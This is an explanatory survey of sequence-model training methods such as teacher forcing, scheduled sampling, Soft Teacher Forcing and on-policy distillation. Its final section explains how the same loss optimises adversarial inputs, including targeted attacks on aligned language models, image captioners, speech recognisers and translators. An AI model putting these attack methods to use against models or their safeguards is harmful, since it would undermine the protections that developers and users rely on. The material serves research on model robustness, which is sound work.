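*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept the ordinary architecture and next-token loss but changed the training sequences, copying a later part of the answer to an earlier position between special markers. In the example graph, the training answer might be Q, then M between two markers, then C, M, H. The model has to predict M before it has seen C, so it can't use the arrow from C. Once it has written M, it can find C by taking one step backward.

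With 200,000 examples and paths of length 5, ordinary training solved 50% of graphs with two arms, 20% with five and 5% with 20. Models trained on a mixture of original and rearranged sequences solved all of these graphs, even when they generated the answer without first writing an intermediate node. On graphs with two arms and paths of length 10, they solved about 50% when generating the answer directly. One version, trained on randomly chosen sections of the path, solved 91% when it first wrote its own intermediate goal.

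Thankaraj and colleagues used teacher forcing throughout, so their result supports Frydenlund's view that the arrangement of the training data can determine whether a model learns the task. Their method also requires some knowledge of the problem. They knew which step was hard and left that node out of the copied section, whereas the hard decisions in ordinary text aren't marked.

### Evidence beyond path-star graphs

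The clearest results outside these graphs come from other artificial problems. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Huang and colleagues found only a small improvement, from 60.3% with next-token training to 64.9% when the model predicted seven tokens. Teoh and colleagues, with a different setup, found a much larger one, from 33.1% with next-token training to 57.3% with multi-token prediction of eight additional tokens. Next-latent prediction reached 54.8% with one step and 58.7% with eight. Ordinary models often wrote a false final equation after their earlier steps had made the target unreachable.

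The difference was greater in 3-SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a list of logical conditions is satisfied. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token prediction. This could be because the model has to give the first value before the others, and that value may depend on conditions that involve all the later ones.

Rearranging the data also helped with an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes, raising accuracy from 27% to 48% on graphs with 15 nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three-digit addition, where the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last. A model that received no answer digits as input needed fewer examples than one trained with ordinary teacher forcing, and reversing the digits worked slightly better.

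Teoh and colleagues found a subtler weakness when they trained models on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Given correct prefixes, every model ranked a legal turn first. But when the researchers forced random legal detours on three-quarters of the turns, the ordinary model completed a valid route 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the models trained with multi-token prediction and next-latent prediction. The ordinary model had learned which turns were legal on familiar routes without learning a fully consistent map.

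The benefits are smaller for ordinary language, and there is often a drawback. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The table shows the models' next-token perplexity on similar text and their average accuracy on eight multiple-choice or word-prediction benchmarks.

| Training method | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 10.52 | 58.82 |
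| Multi-token, one additional token | 10.90 | 58.73 |
| Multi-token, two additional tokens | 11.00 | 58.69 |
| Next-latent, one step | 10.83 | 58.79 |
| Next-latent, two steps | 10.88 | 59.21 |

Every alternative made next-token prediction slightly worse. The largest increase in perplexity in the table, from 10.52 to 11.00, corresponds to about 0.045 more loss per token. Only next-latent prediction over two steps improved average accuracy, by 0.4 percentage points, and the gain wasn't consistent across the benchmarks.

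Zuhri and colleagues trained larger models, with about 7 billion parameters, on a similar amount of web text, then trained them further on mathematics or code, depending on the test. In the table, MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and a model gets credit for a problem if any of its 16 attempts works.

| Benchmark | Next token | Next four tokens | Next token and token order |
|---|---|---|---|
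| LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | 55.9 | 53.1 | 57.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 24.3 | 23.4 | 30.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.5 | 50.8 | 55.6 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 21.7 | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.6 | 45.7 | 48.5 |

Token order prediction did best on four of the five, and its perplexity on LAMBADA was lower than with next-token training (7.64 compared with 7.97). Its largest gain was on general knowledge, where planning is unlikely to matter much, so better planning may not be the main reason for the improvement. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to multi-token prediction. To keep parameter counts similar during training, Zuhri and colleagues removed three shared layers to make room for its additional heads, so the network that generates text is shallower.

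Gloeckle and colleagues, who introduced the current form of multi-token prediction in 2024, found that it helped with code only in models above roughly one to three billion parameters. Developers also have reason to use it for speed, because the additional heads can draft several tokens for the main model to check in one pass. Its adoption in DeepSeek-V3 and other large models is therefore not in itself evidence that next-token training had left those models unable to plan.

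Bachmann and Nagarajan's most ambitious example is fiction. If a friend's betrayal later turns out to be part of a secret plan, the writer must have decided on the plan before describing the betrayal. During training, a teacher-forced model is given the betrayal and the explanation before it predicts the resolution, so it could learn to fit the resolution without learning to prepare for it. Bachmann and Nagarajan present this as a conjecture and say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues came closest to testing it, using short synthetic stories. They measured how well a simple linear predictor could recover words up to 20 tokens ahead from each model's internal vectors, and next-latent prediction did best. This shows that the vectors contain more information about what comes next, but it doesn't show that the model writes better plots.

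## What happens when training departs from the correct prefix?

Unlike multi-token prediction, some training methods change the prefix to make training more like free-running generation. If the prefix differs from the one in the data, the next token in the data may no longer be the right target, a problem that teacher forcing doesn't have.

### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling puts correct and self-generated tokens in the same prefix. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied these steps at each position of a training sequence:

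1. The model predicts a distribution for the next token from the current prefix.
2. The program computes the usual cross-entropy loss against the correct token.
3. The program flips a biased coin. With probability ε, it adds the correct token to the prefix. Otherwise, it adds a token chosen by the model.

The probability ε of feeding the model the correct previous token starts close to 1, because an untrained model's own choices are almost random, and falls during training. One suggested schedule sets ε = k / (k + exp(i/k)) at training step i. With k = 1,000, ε is 0.87 after 5,000 steps and 0.04 after 10,000.

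Bengio and colleagues tested the method on image captions. Both scores in the table measure overlap with captions written by people.

| Tokens in the training prefix | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Same schedule, with random words instead of the model's | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 | 49.7 |

A system trained this way won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. But putting random words in the prefix produced between a fifth and a half of the improvement on its own, so part of the benefit came from making the prefix less reliable, even with errors the model wouldn't make. The method also raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1 in parsing, where the model writes out a sentence's grammatical structure.

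### The wrong optimum

Scheduled sampling changes the prefix but keeps the original target. If the reference is "The dog chased the ball" and the model replaces "dog" with "big", the model is trained to continue "The big" with "chased". Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that because of such mismatches, the wrong distribution achieves the lowest loss, even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

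A two-letter example shows why. Half the training sequences are AA and the other half are BB, so a correct model always repeats the first letter. Let q = 1 − ε be the probability of replacing the first letter. The model has learned that A and B are equally common in first position, so the replacement is a fair random letter. An A can end up in the prefix in three ways:

- The data had an A and the program kept it, with probability 0.5(1 − q). The target is A.
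- The data had an A and the program replaced it with another A, with probability 0.25q. The target is A.
- The data had a B and the program replaced it with an A, with probability 0.25q. The target is B.

These add up to 0.5, so the best prediction of A after A is (0.5 − 0.25q) / 0.5 = 1 − q/2.

| Replacement probability q | Best probability of A after A | Generated pairs that are AB or BA |
|---|---|---|
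| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The correct model gives B no probability after A, so its expected loss is infinite for any q above zero. A model that started out perfect would get worse as training continued.

For any sequence of two tokens, Huszár writes the objective as a sum of KL divergences. With D for the data and M for the model, it is, up to a constant,

KL(D₁ ‖ M₁) + (1 − q) × average of KL(D₂|₁ ‖ M₂|₁) + q × average of KL(D₂ ‖ M₂|₁)

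Here D₁ is the distribution of the first token, D₂ is the distribution of the second token on its own, and D₂|₁ is the distribution of the second token given the first. The last term rewards the model for ignoring the first token when it predicts the second. At q = 1, nothing counteracts this, and a recurrent network could reach the optimum by counting positions and ignoring the words.

This matches the collapse of the captioning model that always received its own tokens, although that model also had to start learning from nonsense. Huszár speculated that scheduled sampling still won a competition because training had stopped before the model converged.

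The choice of tasks may also have helped. If the input determines whether the model should write AA or BB, the second letter depends only on the input, so D₂|₁ and D₂ are the same and the objective has the right optimum. Parsing is close to this case because most sentences have one correct parse. On path-star graphs, where random replacement helped models learn, the prompt also determines the whole answer. The objection is therefore most serious for open-ended text, where the next word depends heavily on the words before it.

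### A parallel version for transformers

Scheduled sampling barely slowed training for Bengio and colleagues, since a recurrent network processes tokens in order anyway. But it prevents a transformer from training on all the tokens in a sequence in parallel. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019) reports that a small dialogue model ran 47 training steps per second with teacher forcing and 0.13 with scheduled sampling, which is about 360 times slower.

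Duckworth and colleagues make one pass over the correct sequence, sample a replacement for every position at once, mix these with the correct tokens, and train on the mixture. This ran at 35 steps per second. But the model samples each replacement after a correct prefix, so two neighbouring replacements may not fit together. Repeating the pass gradually fixes this. They proved that if every token is replaced, the prefix becomes a true free-running sample after as many passes as there are tokens, but by then the parallel method has no advantage.

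In the dialogue task, the average BLEU score over five runs rose from 14.1 with teacher forcing to 14.7 with the best schedule. These averages do not support the 1.6-point gain claimed in the abstract. Replacing every token reduced the score to 5.6. The summarisation results, measured by overlap with reference summaries, suggest that the benefit may shrink in stronger systems.

| Model and decoding | Teacher forcing | Parallel scheduled sampling |
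|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, greedy decoding | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| Smaller model, beam search | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| Larger model, greedy decoding | 29.3 | 29.4 |
| Larger model, beam search | 31.0 | 30.4 |

The larger model also worked with longer texts, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Judging whole sequences

Other early methods did not specify which token should follow a wrong prefix. Professor forcing, introduced in 2016, trains a second network, the discriminator, to classify whether the model's hidden states come from a correct prefix or a self-generated one. The model keeps its usual loss and is also trained to make the two kinds of hidden states hard for the discriminator to distinguish, which pushes it to behave the same way in both conditions. The discriminator checks only for similar behaviour and does not identify a better next token.

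Sequence-level training scores a complete output. RBC Borealis' *tutorial 7 neural natural language generation sequence level training* describes systems that start with maximum likelihood and then fine-tune with reinforcement learning or minimum risk training, which lowers the expected loss of the outputs the model samples. A good translation can then receive credit even if it differs from the reference at every position. However, the score does not show which token caused a bad result.

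### Soft Teacher Forcing

Soft Teacher Forcing, the 2026 method from Fahes and colleagues, alters the prefix without choosing a replacement token. It uses embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. For each training example, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model once on the correct sequence and records the predicted distribution at every position.
2. It turns each distribution into a "soft token", the average of the vocabulary's embeddings weighted by their predicted probabilities.
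3. It draws a random number α between 0 and 1 and mixes the two vectors: α × soft token + (1 − α) × correct embedding. The question keeps its correct embeddings, so this applies only to the response.
4. It runs the model on the mixed vectors and applies the usual cross-entropy loss with the original targets. Backpropagation goes through this pass only.

Suppose the correct second word is "dog" and the model predicts "cat" with probability 0.6, "dog" with 0.3 and "fox" with 0.1. With α = 0.2, the input at that position is 86% "dog", 12% "cat" and 2% "fox". The next target is still "chased".

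About four-fifths of the α values drawn from Beta(0.1, 0.1) fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most inputs are close to either the correct token or the model's prediction. At test time, the model generates ordinary tokens.

Fahes and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The scheduled sampling baseline is a two-pass version for transformers that also uses soft tokens.

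| Test set | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Soft Teacher Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.70 | 46.38 | 49.28 |
| MATH | 14.44 | 15.04 | 16.20 |
| MathQA | 59.86 | 59.78 | 61.49 |
| AQuA | 38.19 | 39.45 | 42.06 |

These results come from a variant that averages only the five most probable tokens. With the full distribution, accuracy on GSM8K was 48.52%. The full version also beat teacher forcing by 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points on GSM8K with six other models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

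The GSM8K result is the strongest. The MathQA gain is borderline (p = 0.058), and AQuA has only 254 test questions. On AQuA, training on answers alone scored 40.71%, better than teacher forcing on worked solutions, so Soft Teacher Forcing beat the best simple baseline by only 1.35 points. With the smallest Gemma model, Soft Teacher Forcing was slightly worse after 5,000 training steps but clearly better after 10,000.

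Huszár's objection applies less strongly here. In the AA or BB example, the first soft token is an even mixture of A and B. Mixing it with a correct A gives a vector that still leans towards A unless α is 1, and the soft token alone is never close to a pure A. The model can therefore learn that B never follows a pure A. The objection applies more strongly when the model is confidently wrong, because the soft token is then close to the wrong word but is still paired with the original target.

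Why the method works is less clear. Fahes and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they built soft tokens from a long chain of earlier soft tokens, which is closer to free-running generation. If practice on self-generated prefixes were the main benefit, this should have helped. Random noise in the embeddings raised GSM8K accuracy to 45.55% at most, so general disturbance isn't enough to explain the gains either. Fahes and colleagues measured only accuracy, not a quantity such as excess accumulated error, so their results don't show that exposure bias decreased.

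Fahes and colleagues emphasise that blending works better than replacement, though most of their method's lead over scheduled sampling on GSM8K doesn't depend on blending. A version that replaced each embedding with its soft token half the time, without a schedule, still scored 48.63% on GSM8K, but its 13.44% on MATH was below ordinary teacher forcing.

The additional pass made training steps take 42% longer and increased peak memory by 14%. Fahes and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, used models of at most 9 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole network. They did not test whether the gain would remain after later reinforcement learning.

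### Physical simulators and chaotic systems

Researchers still use scheduled sampling to train neural networks that imitate slow physical simulations. *SMORE* (2026) starts training almost entirely on correct states and gradually replaces them with the network's own predictions. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) substitutes a prediction for only the latest input state, with a probability that rises to 0.5 over the first eight epochs. Its scheduled-sampling models used a different batch size and stopping rule from the teacher-forced ones, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prefix.

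Training a model on its own predicted states also creates a problem with the target, because the recorded next state followed the correct state, not the predicted one. The difference may be small if the system naturally returns to a stable path. In a chaotic system, nearly identical states soon move far apart, so the recorded path becomes the wrong target for a model that has drifted even slightly.

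Generalised teacher forcing, which Hess and colleagues proposed for chaotic time series in 2023, pulls the model partway back towards the data at every step:

state passed on = α × state inferred from the data + (1 − α) × state computed by the model

With α = 1 this is ordinary teacher forcing, and with α = 0 the model runs freely. (In Soft Teacher Forcing, α has the opposite meaning, as the weight on the model's prediction.)

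The mixture also controls the size of the gradient. If a small change in the state doubles at each step, it is about a million times larger after 20 steps, and a gradient traced through those steps grows by the same factor. Mixing multiplies the growth per step by 1 − α, so with α = 0.5 the factor is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the gradient stays the same size. A larger α would shrink the gradient, and the model would learn little about long-range effects.

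Soft Teacher Forcing and generalised teacher forcing both average a prediction with the truth. In generalised teacher forcing, the model's states depend on its own earlier states, and backpropagation follows the whole chain. Soft Teacher Forcing instead computes all the predictions in one pass, each from a correct prefix, and sends no gradient back through that pass. A transformer can therefore process all the positions in parallel, but training includes less of the feedback that occurs in use, when the model's predictions become its inputs.

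### Images and video

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in steps. Each step typically starts from a real image with added noise during training, but from the previous step's output during generation. *SOAR* (2026) treats this mismatch as exposure bias along the denoising steps and trains the model to correct the states its own generation process produces.

In a video model that generates frames in order, a fault in one frame can also affect all the later ones. Self-forcing, which Xun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model generate each frame from its own earlier frames during training. Recorded videos don't supply a correct next frame to follow the generated ones, so the loss compares whole generated videos with a target distribution of videos. To keep the computation manageable, they used a model with only a few denoising steps and limited backpropagation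 to part of the process.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) supplies a new target for each prefix that the student generates. A typical version repeats four steps:

1. The student generates a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and response in one pass and gives its own next-token distribution at every position.
3. The program measures the divergence between the student's distribution and the teacher's at each position, and adds up the results.
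4. The optimiser updates the student, so its next response comes from a slightly different distribution.

A good teacher in the AA or BB example predicts A after A and B after B, no matter how the first letter got into the prefix, so the student can learn the right rule from its own samples. The teacher scores the student's response the way a teacher-forced model scores a training text, taking the earlier tokens as given. It can score all the tokens in parallel, but the student still has to generate them one at a time.

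*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to DAgger, an imitation-learning method that asks an expert what to do in states the learner has reached. Its error grows more slowly than quadratically with the horizon, but only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can imitate the expert in those states.

The divergence is often KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalises the student more heavily for generating nonsense than the direction used in cross-entropy training does. Huszár argued in 2015 that this direction was the right one for generating realistic samples, but called it impractical because the true distribution was known only through examples. A teacher model makes it practical because it gives a probability for any text, although the student then learns the teacher's distribution instead of the true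 one.

To save computation, some versions compare only the probabilities that the student and teacher give to the token the student generated. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, and training lowers the token's probability. But this signal doesn't identify a better token. According to Song and Zheng, the update raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. If the student gives "dog" 0.4 and "fox" 0.001, the logit for "dog" rises 400 times as much, even if the teacher gives "fox" a higher probability. Comparing the full distributions avoids this but requires more computation and memory.

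*When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models whose developers used on-policy distillation after pretraining.

### The teacher on unfamiliar prefixes

*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well teachers perform on unfamiliar prefixes by having them finish solutions that a student had started. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of competition mathematics problems. The last row gives the accuracy of each teacher's student working alone.

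| Share of the student's solution given | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 46.6 |
| 50% | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| 90% | 22.4 | 36.5 |
| Student alone | 12.5 | 29.6 |

Both teachers lose accuracy when they continue a student's partial solution, but unfamiliarity with the prefix may not be the main cause. Qwen3-4B's student gets seven out of eight problems wrong, so many of its prefixes contain an error that the teacher has to correct. Zhang and colleagues had no control in which the teacher continued its own partial solutions, and they acknowledge that prefix length or difficulty could contribute to the decline. Even when continuing from 90% of a student's solution, both teachers reached the right answer more often than the student did.

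Two other experiments also suggest that the quality of the prefix matters. In *O²PD* (2026), the teacher's accuracy on a mathematics test fell as the student's prefix grew longer, but the student's accuracy rose when it continued longer prefixes from the teacher. An unfamiliar prefix can therefore help a model if it is good. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separated successful solutions from failed ones and found a marked decline as prefixes from failed solutions grew longer. Its method therefore trains on the whole response when the student succeeds and only on the beginning when the student fails.

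*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "reversed exposure bias". Part of its evidence is that the teacher gives the student's chosen tokens lower probabilities than the student does. This is weak evidence. If the student samples from its own distribution, the average difference in log-probability is KL(student ‖ teacher), which is never negative, so the student would be more confident on average even if the teacher's predictions were perfect. The drop in accuracy after student prefixes is more informative.

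Wang and colleagues have a teacher model score each step of a student's solution by the average log-probability it gives to the step's tokens. If the score falls too low, the method goes back to the step where it dropped most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before that step. The training text keeps the student's mistake, followed by a transition and the teacher's correction. Training on this text is ordinary fine-tuning, so the method uses teacher forcing to teach recovery from mistakes. It improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

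Zhang and colleagues retrained the teacher instead. They cut student solutions at random points and used reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for finishing them correctly. Qwen3-4B's accuracy when continuing from half a student solution rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, but its accuracy from scratch fell by 6.6 points. Its student still averaged 35.3% with the retrained teacher, compared with 31.5% with the original, so a teacher's own test score does not fully predict how well it will teach. In the two pairings where they compared the methods, this retraining also worked better than the same amount of reinforcement learning on complete problems.

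In *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let the teacher write several tokens after selected student prefixes. The teacher becomes more certain as it continues, which makes the training signal less noisy, but its text also moves further from what the student would write. They therefore vary the length of the continuation.

### Reinforcement learning and cost

Reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole response, while on-policy distillation gives a signal at every token, even if every response in a batch is wrong. But rewarding correct answers doesn't require a stronger model, and it can favour solutions that no available teacher would write.

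Qwen3's developers reported in 2025 that a student with 8 billion parameters scored 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. The distillation figure excludes the compute used to produce the teacher.

The two methods can also be combined. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average score by only 0.6 points. A teacher of the student's size, made by applying reinforcement learning to a copy of the student, raised the score by 12.4 points. One possible reason is that the student's prefixes were more like text the smaller teacher would produce, but the two teachers also differed in ability and training.

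The table compares the work each method requires for a transformer and one training text or response of n tokens.

| Method | Work beyond one teacher-forced training pass | Reported effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original scheduled sampling | About n successive predictions | About 360 times slower |
| Parallel scheduled sampling | One parallel pass | 26% fewer steps per second |
| Soft Teacher Forcing | One parallel pass | 42% more time per step |
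| On-policy distillation | n successive predictions by the student and one parallel pass by the teacher | No matched figure |
| Reinforcement learning | n successive predictions for each attempt, and a way to score it | No matched figure |

The speeds come from different models and hardware, so they show only how each method compares with teacher forcing in its own experiment. Developers can limit the time spent generating text by using teacher forcing for most of training and switching to the student's own responses at the end. A student that already writes sensible text also gives the teacher better prefixes to score.

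## How does the same loss serve to optimise adversarial inputs?

The training methods so far all adjust a model's parameters. Someone with access to a trained model can use the same loss to make an adversarial input, by keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the input until a chosen output becomes probable.

### One loss, two variables

For an input x, an output y of n tokens and a model with parameters θ, the loss is

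L(θ, x) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t from 1 to n

| | Training | Optimising an input |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise L over | θ | x |
| Keep fixed | The inputs and outputs in the data | The parameters and the chosen output |
| Prefix for each prediction | Earlier tokens from the data | Earlier tokens of the chosen output |
| Main limit on the solution | The model's architecture | x must be a valid input, often close to an ordinary one |

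When someone has chosen the output in this way, L is the target loss. A "correct" token is one that matches the target, even if the target is absurd or unrelated to the input.

Training and input optimisation both start backpropagation from the same gradient at the logits, which is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights. Input optimisation propagates the gradient through the frozen layers to the input x, changes x slightly, and repeats with the same target. Fitting a single target this way would be overfitting in training, but it is the aim of input optimisation.

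### A two-letter target

Suppose a frozen model takes one number x as its input and writes two letters, each of them a or b. The target is "b a". The model's probabilities are p(b) = σ(x) for the first letter and p(a after b) = σ(2x − 1) for the second, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Then

L(x) = −log σ(x) − log σ(2x − 1)

dL/dx = −(1 − σ(x)) − 2(1 − σ(2x − 1))

At x = 0, the two letters have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.27, and the loss is 0.693 + 1.313 = 2.006. The gradient is −0.5 − 1.462 = −1.962, so increasing x lowers the loss. A gradient descent step with step size 0.5 moves x to 0.981.

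| Steps taken | x | p(b) | p(a after b) | Probability of "b a" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.006 |
| 1 | 0.981 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.642 |
| 2 | 1.394 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.376 |

The second letter supplies about three-quarters of the first gradient. It can do this because the program gives the model "b" as the prefix without waiting for the model to write it. Each position in the target therefore contributes to the gradient from the first pass onward.

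Free-running output provides no gradient for optimising x. With greedy decoding, the model starts with "a" if x is below 0, writes "b b" if x is between 0 and 0.5, and writes "b a" if x is above 0.5. The output changes only at those two points, so it blocks the gradient, as sampled tokens do in training. At x = −1, by contrast, the target loss has a gradient of −2.64, so gradient descent moves x in the right direction. Free-running output also gives no information about p(a after b) when the model starts with "a", because the second prediction then follows the wrong letter.

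Free-running optimisation also takes more computation as outputs get longer. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues wanted any output of a certain kind, not one exact string. Checking a long output for that property would have required generating it token by token and backpropagating through one pass per token. They instead targeted a short string at the start of the response, which needs only one pass. For targets of more than one token, they describe using standard teacher forcing, computing the loss "as if the model had correctly predicted all prior output tokens".

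The loss measures only the probability of one target output, just as it does in training on one reference wording. The search may therefore miss an input that is easier to find and produces a different output that would serve equally well.

### Pixels can be rounded, words often can't

The toy input can take any value, which is nearly true of images and sound. A pixel usually has 256 brightness levels, so after optimisation the program rounds each value to the nearest level. If x were a pixel value between 0 and 1, 0.981 would become 250/255, or about 0.980, and the loss would rise by less than 0.001.

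A text input must consist of whole tokens. Gradient descent can move the embeddings freely, but the result is rarely the embedding of a real token, and the nearest real one may be far away.

One common approach is to relax the choice of token into a vector of probabilities over the vocabulary. The model then receives a weighted average of embeddings, like the soft tokens in Soft Teacher Forcing. Suppose the toy model's vocabulary has only two input tokens, with values 0 and 2. A mixture of about 51% of the first and 49% of the second gives x = 0.981 and a low loss of 0.642. But rounding selects the first token because it has the larger weight, which returns x to 0 and the loss to 2.006. The second token would have been a good choice, giving the target a probability of 0.84.

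In this case, another optimisation step would solve the problem by moving most of the weight to the second token. In other cases, more steps don't help, because the best mixture doesn't correspond to any token. If the target's probability were exp(−(x − 1)²), an even mixture would give a probability of 1, while either token alone would give 0.37.

Researchers reduce the rounding error by penalising vectors that are far from real embeddings, or by rounding after every step so that the next gradient is computed at a valid input. They can also use the gradient only to suggest token changes, then compute the loss for real tokens. All three methods are slower or less reliable than gradient descent on an image.

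### Exact captions for altered photographs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, applied the target loss to a system that writes captions for photographs. One network turns the image into a vector, and a recurrent network writes the caption from it. They minimised

c × L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖²

where δ is the change to the photograph, ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, and c controls the balance between reaching the target and keeping the change small. The words of the target caption served as the recurrent network's inputs.

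For each of 1,000 photographs, the target was a caption that the system had written for a different photograph, so the system could certainly produce it. An attempt succeeded only if the new caption matched the target exactly, and 95.8% of attempts did. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a stop sign led the system to caption it as a brown teddy bear on a bed.

The 95.8% comes from a variant of the loss that uses a margin instead of cross-entropy. At each position, it takes

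max(−ε, largest logit of any other word − logit of the target word)

If the target word has a logit of 5, the next best has 3 and ε is 1, this term is at its minimum of −1 and has no gradient. Cross-entropy would keep pushing the logit up, even though the target word already has the highest one. The margin directs the optimisation towards words that still need changing, though Chen and colleagues report similar results with cross-entropy. Both versions use teacher forcing, because the prefix comes from the target caption.

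Fooling the image network alone was much less effective. Two established attacks made the network assign a chosen label to every test photograph, but at most 35% of the resulting captions contained a word from that label or from a broader category. The optimiser needs gradients that pass through the caption-writing part of the system to control a sentence.

Chen and colleagues also tried targets of one to three keywords that could appear anywhere in the caption. This makes teacher forcing awkward because no complete target sentence is available to use as the prefix. They started with the system's original caption as the prefix and regularly replaced it with the caption for the current version of the image. At each stage, the loss favoured making each keyword the top choice at whichever position was easiest. Between 96.0% and 97.5% of attempts succeeded, so the attack can work without a fixed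 target sentence, although having one is convenient.

### Speech recognition without a forced prefix

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) changed recordings so that the speech recogniser DeepSpeech would transcribe them as chosen phrases. They used DeepSpeech's training loss but didn't need teacher forcing, because DeepSpeech doesn't predict each character from the ones before it.

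DeepSpeech instead predicts a character or a blank for each frame, at 50 frames per second. A decoder merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so "a a b (blank) (blank) b" becomes "abb". The probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all the frame sequences that reduce to it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. This loss, called connectionist temporal classification, is differentiable and needs no output prefix. In general, input optimisation therefore needs a differentiable loss, which teacher forcing provides for autoregressive models.

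The test used 100 recordings with ten incorrect target phrases each. Every attempt produced an exact transcription of the target phrase. The added sound was on average 31 decibels below the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. Longer targets needed a slightly louder added sound, by about 0.1 decibels per additional character. Starting from classical music instead of speech also required a louder added sound, with a peak about 10% as high as the music's.

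Carlini and Wagner then looked for quieter changes. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but minimising the training loss also means making the first three more certain. They avoided this with a margin loss, which lowered the average distortion from −31 to −38 decibels. But the new recordings worked reliably only with greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcripts often came close to the target without matching it.

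In these experiments, the recogniser received the altered file directly, not through a loudspeaker and microphone. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the changes under louder sounds and still made the recogniser output every full-sentence target. They also made changes that still worked after simulated room distortions, a step towards attacks that work over the air.

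### Translation and the rounding problem

Translation systems take text as input, so attacking them means optimising over discrete tokens. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to do this with gradients. The goal was to make recurrent networks for translation and summarisation include chosen keywords in their output. The attack used a margin loss like the one for captions and let each keyword appear at any position.

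Optimising the embeddings freely and replacing each with its nearest real word only at the end failed on all 100 test sentences. The proposed method instead makes this replacement after every step. It also adds one penalty to keep most input words unchanged and another to keep the vectors near real embeddings.

| Task | Keywords | Success | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (Gigaword, 30-word inputs) | 1 | 99.8% | 2.0 |
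| | 2 | 96.5% | 5.0 |
| | 3 | 43.0% | 8.9 |
| English–German translation (11.5-word inputs) | 1 | 100% | 1.8 |
| | 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| | 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

Forcing three keywords into the output was much harder than forcing one, whereas the captioning attack succeeded about equally often with one, two or three. It also required changing almost half the words in the average translation input. Cheng and colleagues concluded that these systems are more robust than image classifiers because their inputs are discrete and their range of possible outputs is enormous. But the captioning and speech systems also have enormous output ranges, and gradient methods controlled them almost perfectly, so the discrete input seems to matter more.

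Some of the successes are also less surprising than the percentages suggest. In several published summarisation examples, the new input words are close in meaning to the keywords, so the summariser is reporting something that the altered input does mention, which is partly what it should do. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* that existing test settings had greatly overestimated the success of targeted attacks on translation, and they propose a new one.

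Success rates also depend on the models and rules of each study. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) used gradients in the embedding space, with a term to keep the input similar to the original. They placed a keyword in the translation of more than 75% of sentences and report a higher rate than *Seq2Sick* in their tests, although *Seq2Sick* had reached 100% in its own study.

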